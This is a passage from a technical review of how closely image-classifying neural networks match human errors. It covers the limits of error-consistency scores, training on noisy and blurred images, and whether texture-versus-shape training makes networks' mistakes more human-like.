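Brain-Score, which includes error consistency among its measures, has the same problem. It does not store the networks' answers to individual images, so the researchers simulated them with the copying model. For each network, they assumed an accuracy in the middle of the range consistent with its score. A transformer trained with CLIP's method came first among the top 30 networks, but any of the others in the top ten could have been second.

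However, overlapping intervals do not prove that two networks are equally consistent with people. Athreya and Malladi (2026), in *More Accurate, Less Human*, point out that when networks are tested on the same images, the choice of images affects all their scores. An unusual set of photographs can raise or lower two networks' scores together. Repeatedly resampling the images, using the same sample for both networks and computing the difference between their scores each time, removes much of this shared variation. It therefore gives a tighter interval for the difference than comparing two separate intervals does. Such a test might separate some of the networks that Klein and colleagues could not, though probably not two whose scores differ by 0.003.

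Resampling images doesn't capture the uncertainty from the choice of people, because every round uses the same observers. Athreya and Malladi compared ten people's responses to 80 silhouettes from the experiment that supplied the benchmark's silhouette data. Among the 45 pairs of people, kappa ranged from 0.150 to 0.812, with an average of 0.489. Only four people judged each of the graded datasets, so four others might have given a noticeably different reference level.

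### Why unequal accuracies lower the maximum

More trials reduce sampling noise, but they do nothing about the score's dependence on accuracy. The formula for kappa divides by 1 minus the expected agreement, as if two observers could agree on every image. They cannot if one is right more often than the other. In the example, the person got 32 more images right than the network did, so they must disagree on at least 32. Geirhos and colleagues give the general rule:

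highest possible agreement = 1 − (difference between the accuracies).

The highest possible agreement here is 1 − (0.75 − 0.55) = 0.80. Expected agreement is 0.525, so kappa can be at most (0.80 − 0.525) / (1 − 0.525) = 0.275 / 0.475, or about 0.58. The two agree on 12 more images than expected by chance, out of a possible 44 more. That is 27 percent of the possible excess, although kappa is only 0.16.

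The maximum falls on both sides of the person's accuracy, but faster above it. The table keeps the person at 75 percent.

| Network's accuracy | Highest possible agreement | Highest possible kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| 65% | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| 75% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 85% | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| 90% | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| 95% | 0.80 | 0.27 |
| 100% | 0.75 | 0 |

A network that becomes more accurate than people can therefore lose consistency without making any new errors. Suppose it starts with the same 40 errors as the person, which gives a kappa of 1. It then learns to classify 24 of those images correctly but still misses the other 16, which raises its accuracy to 90 percent. The person also misses all 16, but kappa has dropped to 0.50.

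The same happens at more realistic scores. Suppose a network is right on 75 percent of the images and has a kappa of 0.30 with the person. If it corrects 24 of its 40 errors, and corrects the errors it shares with the person at the same rate as its other errors, its kappa drops to 0.15.

This makes Noisy Student's low score in 2021 less surprising. Its score of 0.169 was far below its maximum, so the maximum alone cannot explain it. But if the benchmark were a single set of images, and enough of CLIP's errors were corrected at random to raise its accuracy on the distorted images from 71 percent to Noisy Student's 83 percent, CLIP's score would fall from 0.281 to about 0.19. On this rough calculation, most of the difference between the two networks' scores could come from accuracy, and much less from which images they tend to get wrong.

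Unequal accuracies also widen the consistency gap. Klein and colleagues note that people have similar accuracies on the benchmark, while people and networks often differ widely, so pairs of people would be expected to score higher anyway. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from recordings of monkeys' brains. It found an average kappa of 0.13 between networks and the brain and 0.22 between the monkeys, and it attributes the very low scores reported in 2020 at least partly to large differences in accuracy.

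This problem has no simple fix. Klein and colleagues reject leaving out the conditions where the maximum is very low, because each network would then be tested on a different set of conditions and the scores would no longer be comparable. Dividing kappa by its maximum would keep all the conditions, but it would greatly magnify the noise where the maximum is close to 0.

### Can a network be more accurate than people and still err like them?

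Athreya and Malladi argue that kappa can vary even when accuracy is fixed, because it depends on which images the network gets right. They rewrite kappa as a rescaled covariance that measures whether the network tends to succeed on the images that more people get right.

Of 45 models tested on the 80 silhouettes, including closed vision-language models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, 34 were more accurate than people. Thirty of those 34 had a lower kappa with people than people had with each other, and their median was 78 percent of the human level. The other four matched or exceeded the human level, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest kappa. The highest scores were between 0.54 and 0.59, compared with 0.489 for the average pair of people.

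The argument about covariance goes too far. A network that classifies every image correctly has results that don't vary, so their covariance with people's results is 0. Some of the 30 models may therefore have fallen short of the human level of consistency partly because they were too accurate. But the four others are good evidence that a network can be more accurate than people on silhouettes and still reach that level. Their scores are uncertain because there are only 80 images, and Athreya and Malladi describe the result as parity with people, not superiority.

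### The best score the benchmark allows

If high accuracy limits consistency, no network can score perfectly on both. Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, worked out the best combinations of the two that the model-vs-human benchmark permits. They kept the people's answers fixed and asked which images an ideal network should get right and which it should get wrong.

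The calculation begins with a single condition, such as one strength of blur. Write p for the network's accuracy, q for one person's accuracy and r for the share of images that both get right. The definition of kappa then becomes

kappa = 2(r − p·q) / (p + q − 2·p·q).

In the earlier example, r is 72/160 = 0.45, and the formula again gives 0.075 / 0.475, or 0.16.

If the number of images the network gets right is fixed, then p is fixed too, because the people's accuracies do not change, and only r can vary. Each image adds to r separately, so the researchers can weight each image by how much a correct answer would raise the network's average kappa with all the people. Broadly, the more people got an image right, the higher its weight. A network that gets exactly 100 images right has the highest possible average kappa when those are the 100 images with the highest weights. Repeating this for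 every number from zero to all of the images gives the highest possible average kappa at each accuracy. The researchers report that GPT-5 Pro, an OpenAI language model, derived this part of the solution and that they checked it.

The benchmark has 46 conditions, and the ideal network can have a different accuracy in each. The researchers added the conditions one at a time, weighting each as the benchmark does. At every step they discarded any combination of accuracies if another was better on accuracy or consistency and at least as good on the other. The remaining combinations form the frontier, along which a network can improve on one measure only by getting worse on the other.

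Error consistency can reach at most 0.674, at an accuracy of 67 percent, and this maximum falls to 0 as accuracy approaches 100 percent. People average 72 percent correct and have a consistency of 0.43 with each other. The best network that the team had not fitted to people's answers, an open version of CLIP that received blurred images, scored 0.37.

A network can agree with people more than they agree with each other. Suppose two people each get half of 160 images right. They are both right on 40, both wrong on 40, and only one of them is right on each of the other 80, so their kappa is 0. A network could match both people on the 80 images where they agree, then match one person on 40 of the remaining images and the other person on the other 40. It would then agree with each person on 120 images, for a kappa of 0.5 with both.

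The gap between 0.37 and 0.674 leaves room for better scores on the benchmark, but 0.674 is not a realistic target. The ideal network is given every person's answers in advance, including random slips that no network could predict from the images. The human level of 0.43 is a more sensible reference, though a network could legitimately score somewhat above it by capturing what people have in common without their individual slips.

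Wolff and colleagues believe that the conflict between accuracy and consistency has causes beyond the formula. They argue that a machine more accurate than people must use image features that people do not, and will therefore generally behave differently from them. That may be true, but the frontier does not prove it. The network that kept 16 of the person's 40 errors also lost half of its kappa, and this could have happened because it used the same features as the person more reliably.

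### Reading a claimed gain

A claim that a type of training makes errors more human should come with a confidence interval for the difference between the two networks' scores, ideally computed by resampling the same images for both. The source of random variation that the interval covers also matters. For example, *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) plots benchmark scores with standard errors from two training runs. These roughly indicate how much a score varies between training runs, but not how much it would vary with other images or other people.

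Error consistency scores should appear alongside the accuracies of both networks and of the people. If a network has become more accurate than people and its kappa has fallen, random corrections alone may explain the fall. But losing accuracy does not automatically raise kappa. If the network that went from 75 to 90 percent returned to 75 percent by adding errors at random, its kappa would fall again, from 0.15 to 0.10. A network that loses accuracy and gains consistency must therefore have changed which images it gets wrong.

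A network's error consistency should be compared with that between people who saw the same images under the same distortion. Pairs of people averaged 0.331 on cue-conflict images in 2020 and 0.489 on the 80 silhouettes, so a network scoring 0.33 would match people on the first set but reach only two thirds of their level on the second. Agreement also varies with how hard a distortion is for people, so the benchmark-wide 0.43 is a poor reference for any single dataset. Brain-Score adjusts for this by dividing a network's score in each condition by the human-to-human score there, although any noise in the human score then also affects the network's result.

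## Does training on distorted images make a network's errors more human?

The simplest way to prepare a network for noisy or blurred images is to include them in its training set. This greatly raises accuracy when the test uses the same distortion. There is little evidence that it also makes the network err on the same images that people do, partly because the main experiments measured only accuracy.

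Samuel Dodge and Lina Karam took networks already trained on ordinary photographs and trained them further on noisy or blurred images. As they reported in *Can the early human visual system compete with Deep Neural Networks?* (2017), this brought the networks close to human accuracy at most distortion strengths, but people were still more accurate at the strongest ones.

### One distortion at a time

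A year later, Geirhos and colleagues trained networks on distorted images from the start. They used the ResNet-50 design and only the ImageNet photographs in the 16 categories, about a fifth of the full set. The networks had one output per category, so their answers could be compared with people's without converting 1,000 classes into 16.

The researchers trained nine networks, each on a single kind of image: colour photographs, greyscale photographs, or photographs with one of seven distortions. People had judged images with all of these distortions except salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white. The strength of the distortion varied randomly from image to image, over the same levels used in testing.

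The researchers trained each network for 100 passes through the training set, then tested it on every kind of image, with distortions at an intermediate strength. The last column of the table gives the best result among the networks trained on other kinds of altered images.

| Test images | People | Trained on colour photographs | Trained on this distortion | Best network trained on another alteration |
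|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast (5 percent) | 47.6% | 13.1% | 89.4% | 39.8% (low-pass) |
| Low-pass filtering | 49.8% | 21.1% | 92.6% | 29.9% (contrast) |
| High-pass filtering | 48.5% | 18.9% | 78.4% | 16.4% (contrast) |
| Phase noise (90 degrees) | 57.4% | 23.3% | 81.4% | 46.6% (low-pass) |
| Rotation (90 degrees) | 78.5% | 36.5% | 89.0% | 43.3% (greyscale) |
| Uniform noise | 45.6% | 6.2% | 80.3% | 10.2% (salt-and-pepper) |
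| Salt-and-pepper noise | no data | 6.1% | 79.4% | 7.9% (high-pass) |

Every network beat people on the distortion it had trained on, by between 10 and 43 percentage points. The comparison favoured the networks, since they had trained on a huge number of pictures with exactly that distortion, while people had never seen most of these distortions before. But a ResNet-50 can recognise objects in heavy noise or blur if its training images contain those distortions, so the poor performance of ordinary networks isn't explained by a limit of the architecture.

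The skill rarely carried over to other distortions. No network in the table reached human accuracy on a distortion it had not trained on. Training on blurred images raised accuracy on phase noise from 23 to 47 percent and also helped with low contrast, but it lowered accuracy on high-pass images from 19 to 12 percent. High-pass filtering leaves only the fine detail that blurring removes, so a network that has learned to do without that detail is badly prepared for these images. Training on rotated images lowered accuracy on blurred ones from 21 to 8 percent.

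The most surprising result was that networks trained on one kind of noise did poorly on the other, although the two look much alike to a person. The network trained on salt-and-pepper noise correctly classified only 10.2 percent of pictures with uniform noise, and the network trained on uniform noise correctly classified 6.2 percent of those with salt-and-pepper noise. Guessing would give 6.25 percent.

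The network trained on uniform noise also failed on ordinary colour photographs, with an accuracy of 8.1 percent. Its training images were all greyscale, with contrast lowered to 30 percent before the noise was added, so they included no ordinary photographs. A network trained on half colour photographs and half noisy images reached 97.9 percent accuracy on the photographs and 84.6 percent on the noisy images.

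### Mixing distortions

Geirhos and colleagues tested in two ways whether a network needs to see several distortions before it learns anything general about them. First, they trained networks on an equal mix of images with uniform noise and one other kind of image, for 200 passes instead of 100. These networks did better than the earlier ones on both kinds of training image and on some others. The longer training may explain much of this, because a network trained on uniform noise alone also improved, from 80 to 90 percent, with 200 passes.

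In one case, a network did better than people on a distortion that was not nominally part of its training mixture. The network trained on noisy and blurred images got 79 percent right at 5 percent contrast, compared with 48 percent for people. However, its noisy training images already had reduced contrast, so low contrast was not really new to it. On high-pass images, phase noise, rotation and blur, no network trained on a two-part mixture matched people unless the mixture included that distortion.

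Second, the researchers trained two networks on eight kinds of image at once, leaving out only one kind of noise, different for each network. Both networks handled all eight kinds well and were more accurate than people on every distortion with human data. On the noise left out, their accuracy was still close to chance. The network that had not seen uniform noise got 11.0 percent of those images right, and the one that had not seen salt-and-pepper noise got 13.6 percent. A network trained on the missing noise would have scored over 70 percent.

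Geirhos and colleagues concluded that adding distortions to the training set may not be enough for general robustness, because nobody can train a network on every possible distortion. In their experiments, training a ResNet-50 on eight kinds of image, including one kind of noise, was not enough to prepare it for a different kind of noise. They used only one network design and a fairly small training set, so a larger and more varied mixture might still work.

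### Why these results say nothing about individual errors

The accuracy gains in these experiments are large and clear. However, Geirhos and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that the 2018 human data cannot be used to measure whether error consistency also increased, because each viewer saw different images.

This limit matters because a network could go from 6 to 80 percent accuracy on noisy images in very different ways. It might learn to pick out the outlines that people see through the noise, in which case it would miss the images where noise hides the outline. Or it might learn statistical patterns for each category that survive this particular noise but that no person could see. The failure to transfer from one type of noise to another is indirect evidence for the second possibility.

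The large gains in accuracy could also explain much of any change in error consistency after this kind of training. As with the networks that outperform people on the benchmark, the gap in accuracy between network and person limits how high kappa can go. For the blurred images in the table, a network trained on blur could have a kappa of at most 0.15 with a person of average accuracy, while the network trained on colour photographs could reach 0.42. For uniform noise, training instead raises the maximum, from 0.15 to 0.34.

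A better test could use existing data from people. The 2021 benchmark includes several people's answers to the same images for all six distortions that people judged in 2018, and its images are adapted from the 2018 ones. Researchers could train two networks that differ only in whether their training images contain noise, then compare each with people on the benchmark's images. They could stop the noise training early, when the network is about as accurate as people, so that the maximum kappa stays high. They could also test both networks on a distortion that neither had seen.

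The 52 networks that Geirhos and colleagues scored in 2021 include neither the distortion-trained networks of 2018 nor any trained with AugMix, a popular method that blends several altered copies of each picture into one training image. The 2021 ranking therefore does not directly show whether augmentation designed specifically to make networks robust to noise and blur also makes their errors more human.

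### Gains from cropping, recolouring and blurring

The closest evidence in the 2021 study comes from SimCLR, a method that trains a network without labels. SimCLR makes two altered copies of each photograph and trains the network to produce similar internal descriptions of both. The alterations are random cropping, resizing and flipping, colour changes, and blur.

Geirhos and colleagues found that most of the eight networks trained without labels did no better on distorted images than ordinary networks. The three SimCLR networks, however, were much more accurate on images with uniform noise, low contrast or high-pass filtering, even though they had been trained on images altered in other ways.

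SimCLR networks might have generalised well because learning without labels gave them more general knowledge of objects, or because of the augmentations applied to their training images. To separate these explanations, the researchers compared SimCLR networks, at two sizes, with networks that Katherine Hermann and her collaborators had trained with labels on images augmented in the same way. The networks trained with labels generalised just as well, so the good generalisation came from the augmentations rather than from learning without labels.

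This is better evidence for augmentation than the 2018 experiments, because the accuracy gains extended to distortions outside the training set. It also makes SimCLR useful for testing whether such gains make a network's errors more human-like. The table compares three SimCLR networks with three trained on ImageNet in the ordinary way.

| Network | Accuracy on distorted images | Raw agreement with people | Error consistency with people |
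|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 55.9% | 0.665 | 0.208 |
| ResNet-50, separately trained | 54.5% | 0.654 | 0.178 |
| Wide ResNet-50 | 56.6% | 0.663 | 0.176 |
| SimCLR, normal width | 59.6% | 0.667 | 0.179 |
| SimCLR, double width | 64.4% | 0.686 | 0.180 |
| SimCLR, four times the width | 67.7% | 0.698 | 0.179 |

The SimCLR networks were 4 to 12 points more accurate than the first ResNet-50, but their error consistency was lower, at about 0.18. The second ResNet-50 scored 0.178. It comes from a set of adversarially trained networks, but with the permitted alteration set to zero, so its training was in effect ordinary. Two ordinary networks with the same design can evidently differ by 0.03, as much as SimCLR differs from the first ResNet-50, so SimCLR's lower score doesn't show that the augmentations made errors less human.

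The scores also do not show an improvement. The largest SimCLR network was 8 points more accurate than the smallest but had the same error consistency, 0.179. If a network corrected its errors at random, the same rise in accuracy would lower the score to about 0.155, according to a rough calculation that treats the benchmark as a single set of images. The larger network may therefore have corrected slightly more errors on images that people get right than chance would predict. But the difference of 0.024 is too small to support a conclusion, and it comes from the width of the network, not the augmentations.

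The three distortions on which SimCLR improved most may help to explain the flat score. Noise, low contrast and high-pass filtering are among the twelve datasets on which the more robust networks of 2021 were no more consistent with people than the others. Augmentation therefore raised accuracy most on distortions where higher accuracy had not made other networks' errors more human either.

The paper plots accuracy and error consistency for the matched networks on each graded dataset, but its overall ranking leaves out the ones trained with labels. SimCLR's overall score therefore reflects both the augmentations and any effect of learning without labels. The other networks that learned without labels scored between 0.138 and 0.177, so learning this way may have lowered SimCLR's score and hidden a small benefit of the augmentations.

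### Accuracy over the full range of distortion

The 2018 and 2021 experiments tested each distortion at a handful of strengths. *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) covered the whole range, from an intact picture to one with nothing left to recognise. It used 14 distortions, mostly noise and blur, along with frost and changes in brightness and colour.

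The online study collected about 70,000 answers to distorted pictures from 7,718 people, following the procedure of the Tübingen experiments. It could not control screens and viewing distance as a laboratory does, but its many participants give a better estimate of the average person's accuracy.

The settings of a distortion are a poor guide to how much it harms a picture. Brightening may make the object in a dark photograph easier to see but wash out the object in a pale one. Shen and colleagues therefore measured the damage to each picture with an existing formula that estimates how much of the original visual information survives. Damage runs from 0 for an intact picture to 1 for a complete loss. They fitted a smooth curve of accuracy against damage for people and for each network, and used its average height as the overall accuracy.

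They then calculated how close a network comes to people:

human-relative robustness = 1 − (average human lead / average human accuracy).

The score counts the gap in accuracy only at distortion levels where people do better than the network, so a network cannot make up for poor results on mildly distorted images by beating people on badly distorted ones. A score of 1 means the network is at least as accurate as people at every level of distortion.

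None of the 21 networks reached 1 for Gaussian noise, which adds random values that are usually small and occasionally large. The 21 included networks trained with AugMix and NoisyMix, two methods for making networks robust to distortions. The three networks closest to people overtook them only when damage exceeded 0.85. Across the 14 distortions, the networks fell furthest short on blurred images.

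This seems to contradict the 2021 finding that the best networks match or beat people on most distorted datasets. The two studies tested different distortions and networks, and Noisy Student, the most accurate network of 2021, was not among the 21. Shen and colleagues also gave equal weight to every level of distortion, including mild levels that barely affect people, while the benchmark leaves out undistorted pictures and uses only a few levels.

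The choice of distortion strengths can change which kind of robustness training looks better. ImageNet-C, the standard test of robustness to noise, blur and similar changes, uses five strengths per distortion. For Gaussian noise, these cover almost none of the milder half of the range. Two versions of NoisyMix had nearly the same accuracy on ImageNet-C, but one was clearly better over the full range. Two networks trained partly or wholly on restyled pictures ranked in the opposite order over the full range from their order on ImageNet-C.

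### What retraining did to the accuracy gap

Shen and colleagues also tested how much a little training on distorted images could narrow the gap. They further trained a standard ResNet-50 on about 12,000 ImageNet pictures distorted over the full range. Five passes through the pictures were usually enough to show progress. The human accuracies in the table are derived from the networks' accuracies and their human-relative scores.

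| Distortion | People | ResNet-50 before | ResNet-50 after | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median blur (replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbours) | 84% | 53% | 69% | 53% |
| Glass blur (shuffles nearby pixels, as if seen through frosted glass) | 82% | 47% | 65% | 51% |
| Frost (lays ice crystals over the picture) | 81% | 43% | 58% | 38% |

Brief retraining on a small set of images closed about 40% to 50% of the accuracy gap. A network that had been trained on restyled images also improved, by 9 to 24 points. These gains were on the same kinds of distortion used in the retraining images, so they fit the 2018 pattern of large gains on familiar distortions. They do not show how well the retrained networks would perform on a new kind.

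The study also reports prediction consistency, which is easy to confuse with error consistency. It is the share of pictures to which an observer gives the same answer before and after the distortion, whether or not that answer is right. On median blur, retraining raised it from 57 to 73 percent, closer to the human level of about 85 percent. Like accuracy, this measure compares two averages, so it can't be used to tell whether a network and a person make the same errors. Both could keep their answers on 85 percent of the pictures but change them on entirely different ones.

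In Shen and colleagues' data, human accuracy curves were statistically indistinguishable across four kinds of noise, and also across five kinds of blur. The four kinds of noise included uniform noise and impulse noise, which is closely related to salt-and-pepper noise. In 2018, Geirhos and colleagues had no human data on salt-and-pepper noise, but guessed from how the images looked that people would find it about as hard as uniform noise. Shen and colleagues' data support that guess, at least for average accuracy.

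On badly damaged pictures, networks were more accurate with uniform noise than with Gaussian noise. The gap between kinds of noise was larger for the 2018 networks. Training could bring one of them to about 80 percent accuracy on salt-and-pepper noise but leave it at 10 percent on uniform noise. People scored 46 percent on the uniform noise, and that difference in accuracy alone would keep the network's kappa with an average person below about 0.24, however well it handled the noise it was trained on.

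## Does training against reliance on texture make errors more human?

Training on distorted images prepares a network for particular kinds of distortion, but training can also change which cues the network uses. If networks err on different images from people because they rely on texture while people rely on shape, then training them on images with uninformative textures should make their errors more like people's. This training has closed about half of the consistency gap on cue-conflict images, but there is much less evidence for other kinds of image.

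### How strongly networks prefer texture

To make the cue-conflict images, Geirhos and colleagues combined 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds with 48 pictures of textures. The texture pictures showed animal skin or fur, or many copies of the same man-made object, such as bottles side by side. The researchers used style transfer to repaint each object with the surface patterns of a texture picture. All four networks they tested had classified every original picture correctly, so the networks could recognise each cue on its own.

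Ten people and the four networks then classified 1,280 of these combinations. The researchers summarised the answers as

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers).

People had a shape bias of 95.9 percent. The networks' biases were much lower, at 17.2 percent for VGG-16, 22.1 for ResNet-50, 31.2 for GoogLeNet and 42.9 for AlexNet. In a control experiment, the researchers told ten other people to ignore the shapes and click on the texture's category. They still showed a substantial shape bias, so the result doesn't depend on how people understood the neutral instructions.

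### Making texture useless

Geirhos and colleagues suspected that networks rely on texture because it is enough to classify ImageNet photographs. They therefore built Stylized-ImageNet, in which every ImageNet picture has the style of a painting chosen at random from a set of about 79,000. A lemur keeps its outline, but unrelated brushstrokes replace its fur. A network trained on these pictures has to predict the label mainly from shape. The researchers used a different style-transfer method to make the cue-conflict test images, so a network could not do well on that test merely by learning the quirks of one method.

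They checked that local texture was no longer enough to identify the class by training BagNet-9, which uses only patches of 9 by 9 pixels. The correct class was among its top five predictions for 70 percent of ordinary photographs but only 10 percent of stylized ones, even after training on stylized images. For ResNet-50, which can combine information from across the image, the figures were 93 and 79 percent.

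Training on Stylized-ImageNet raised ResNet-50's shape bias to 81 percent. The network's architecture was unchanged, so its earlier reliance on texture must have come largely from the training data.

### The effect on errors

In 2020, Geirhos and colleagues measured error consistency with people for four ResNet-50 networks with different amounts of stylized training. They list the scores by shape bias without naming the networks. The score of 0.068 is the ordinary ResNet-50's, and the shape bias of 81.4 percent matches the network trained only on stylized images. The other two appear to be networks trained on both stylized images and ordinary photographs. One of these had further training on ordinary photographs, which make texture useful again, so it presumably has the lower shape bias of the two.

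The table also lists each network's accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs and its error on ImageNet-C, a test that uses corrupted images. The ImageNet-C error is scaled so that AlexNet's is 100, and lower is better.

| Training images | Shape bias | Error consistency with people (cue conflict) | ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet-C error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 21.4% | 0.068 | 76.1% | 76.7 |
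| Stylized only | 81.4% | 0.195 | 60.2% | 77.3 |
| Both | 34.7% | 0.098 | 74.6% | 69.3 |
| Both, then photographs alone | 20.5% | 0.066 | 76.7% | 73.8 |

Pairs of people had an average consistency of 0.331 on the same cue-conflict images. Training on stylized images alone reduced the gap between this figure and model-human consistency from 0.263 to 0.136. Training on both stylized images and photographs helped much less, and the benefit disappeared after further training on photographs.

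Part of this gain comes from the larger number of shape answers, which count as correct. The ordinary ResNet-50 gave so few shape answers that its kappa could be at most about 0.12. If the stylized network chose the shape on half of the images, its maximum would be about 0.44. Its score of 0.195 would then be a somewhat smaller share of its maximum than the ordinary network's 0.068 is of its own.

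A higher maximum does not raise kappa by itself, so the stylized network must have recognised shapes more often on the images where people also recognised them. But it is unclear whether the network matches people's successes and failures any better than expected from its higher accuracy.

The 2020 comparison covers only cue-conflict images, so it does not show whether consistency with people also improves on edges, silhouettes or noise. A large gain on silhouettes seems unlikely, because in the 2021 comparisons between networks, an ordinary ResNet-50 and one trained on stylized images mostly failed on the same silhouettes, with an error consistency of 0.67. On edge images their error consistency was only 0.10, so consistency with people could change a lot in either direction.

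The 2018 texture study reports only accuracy for noise. The network trained on Stylized-ImageNet did better than the ordinary one on almost every distortion tested, except blur, without training on any of them. However, the human data in that comparison came from the experiments in which each viewer saw different images. The 52 networks ranked in 2021 include none trained on Stylized-ImageNet, so that ranking doesn't show whether such training makes errors more human.

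### Does shape bias make networks robust?

Geirhos and colleagues proposed that the stylized network was more robust because it used shape. They argued that noise easily disrupts texture, while an object's shape stays relatively stable. Reliance on shape would also explain why people cope so well with distortion.

Their own ImageNet-C results fit this explanation poorly. The stylized network had by far the highest shape bias, but its error was slightly higher than the ordinary network's. That comparison is unfair to the stylized network, which was already 16 points less accurate on undistorted photographs. The network that was trained on photographs again had no more shape bias than the ordinary one, but its error was 2.9 points lower. This comparison is fairer because the two networks were almost equally accurate on undistorted photographs.

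Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021) ran a more direct test in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?* They trained small ResNet-18 networks on 20 ImageNet categories, using several kinds of altered image. One kind was the edge map, a black-and-white line drawing that a separate network extracts from a photograph. Edge maps contain outlines but almost no texture, so training on them should increase a network's reliance on shape even more than training on stylized photographs does.

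The researchers trained each network first on the altered images and then on a mixture of these and ordinary photographs. All reached about 87 percent accuracy on ordinary photographs, so differences in that accuracy could not explain differences in robustness. The researchers tested the networks on 15 corruptions from ImageNet-C and on 100 cue-conflict images whose shape and texture both belonged to the 20 categories. The table includes shape bias calculated from the researchers' counts.

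| Altered training images | Shape answers | Texture answers | Neither | Shape bias | Accuracy on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 39 | 50 | 22% | 64.7% |
| Stylized photographs | 34 | 2 | 64 | 94% | 77.6% |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 39 | 75% | 62.0% |
| Stylized edge maps | 55 | 6 | 39 | 90% | 71.8% |
| Edge maps and stylized photographs | 62 | 5 | 33 | 93% | 71.6% |
| Photographs blended with stylized edge maps | 22 | 13 | 65 | 63% | 79.0% |

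Training on edge maps quadrupled the number of shape answers but lowered accuracy on corrupted images by almost 3 points. The most robust network, trained on blended images, gave fewer shape answers than any other network except the ordinary one. Mummadi and colleagues concluded that stylized images act as strong data augmentation. In this view, a network becomes robust because it sees natural-looking images in many styles, and its shape bias is a by-product. Styles taken from other ImageNet photographs worked nearly as well as those taken from paintings, which supports this view.

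The researchers also found that an ordinary network already contains a good deal of information about shape. They left its filters unchanged and adjusted only the settings that rescale and shift the filters' outputs. Adjusting these settings on stylized images raised the number of shape answers from 63 to 130 on a larger set of 400 cue-conflict images. Adjusting them on blurred images raised accuracy on the same kind of blur from 43 to 77 percent. The ordinary network had apparently learned useful features but given them little weight.

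These experiments used few categories and small networks, although the researchers report similar results with 200 categories and with larger networks. In *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, Gavrikov and Keuper (2024) compared 48 networks that shared the ResNet-50 design and differed only in training. The training methods included augmented or stylized images, learning without labels, adversarial training and newer training recipes. None of the networks used data from outside ImageNet.

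Most consistently, networks with more shape bias were less accurate on ordinary ImageNet photographs. Adversarial training also raises shape bias, but adversarially trained networks followed different trends. Among the other networks, shape bias did not predict accuracy on corrupted images. It correlated moderately only with accuracy on sketches, cartoons and other renditions, a group of tests that included Stylized-ImageNet itself.

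Together with the edge-map experiment, Gavrikov and Keuper's results make it unlikely that shape bias is the main reason why some networks withstand noise and blur. But a correlation across 48 existing networks can't rule out that shape bias helps in some circumstances, and Gavrikov and Keuper accept that it might be useful in combination with other properties. Neither study measured error consistency, so shape bias could still make errors more human even if it does little for robustness.

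### A ratio that ignores failures

Shape bias leaves out every image for which the observer's answer matches neither the shape nor the texture. A network that gave three shape answers, no texture answers and 97 answers that matched neither would have a shape bias of 100 percent, which is higher than people's.

The counts from Mummadi and colleagues show how much this can matter. The network trained on stylized photographs had the highest shape bias in the table, 94 percent, but it recognised the shape in only 34 images out of 100. The edge-map network recognised 46, but its shape bias was 75 percent because it also gave more texture answers. They compared the number of shape answers and therefore described the edge-map network as more shape-biased, whereas the usual ratio ranks the stylized-photograph network higher.

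Their conclusion about robustness holds with either measure, because edge maps raised both without improving accuracy on corrupted images. They also tested the networks on photographs cut into 16 squares and shuffled, which destroys the overall shape but keeps the texture. The edge-map network classified 28 percent of these correctly and the stylized network 36 percent, which suggests that the edge-map network did depend more on shape.

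When error consistency is calculated, the images that the shape-bias ratio leaves out count as errors. People chose the shape on about 78 percent of all cue-conflict images. A network that chose the shape on 34 percent could have a kappa of at most 0.25 with a typical person, even with a shape bias of 94 percent. A network can therefore have a nearly human shape bias and still make very different errors from people.

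### Do ImageNet networks rely on texture at all?

A more basic challenge comes from Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They argue that a network may prefer texture when two cues conflict because the texture is more conspicuous, even if it depends more on shape in ordinary photographs. They also raise three objections to the cue-conflict experiment:

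- The texture in these images includes colours and small pieces of shape, such as parts of outlines.
- It covers the background as well as the object, so there is more evidence for the texture's category.
- People answered by clicking on icons that show outlines, which may have nudged them towards shape.

Burgert and colleagues therefore removed one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. Twenty people classified versions of 800 photographs, choosing from written category names instead of icons. Some versions were cut into squares and shuffled, using a 3 by 3 grid to disrupt the overall shape or a 6 by 6 grid to disrupt local shape as well. Others had their texture smoothed away or their colour removed. The table gives accuracy as a share of accuracy on the original photographs.

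| Observer | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| Vision transformer | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| CLIP (vision transformer) | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

The basic ResNet-50 kept 80 percent of its accuracy when most fine texture was removed from the images, but only 28 percent after the 6 by 6 shuffle. The researchers concluded that such networks rely mainly on local shape and that better training reduces this reliance.

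That conclusion depends on how thoroughly each alteration removed its cue. By the researchers' measures, smoothing left about half of the texture, while the finer shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape, which may partly explain the larger drop after shuffling. Shuffling also creates artificial edges between squares, and the researchers acknowledge that these could separately affect the networks. Comparing people and networks on the same images is safer. When texture was smoothed, the basic ResNet-50 lost 20 percent of its accuracy, while people lost 2 percent.

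Two controls from the 2018 texture study bear on the objections. In one, Geirhos and colleagues cut textures to the outline of an object and placed them on a white background. Networks preferred texture less strongly on these images, which supports the objection about backgrounds, though the researchers found the results hard to interpret because shape and texture were less distinct. In the other, people struggled to ignore shape even when told to. The icons were on the screen there too, but they alone are unlikely to explain this difficulty.

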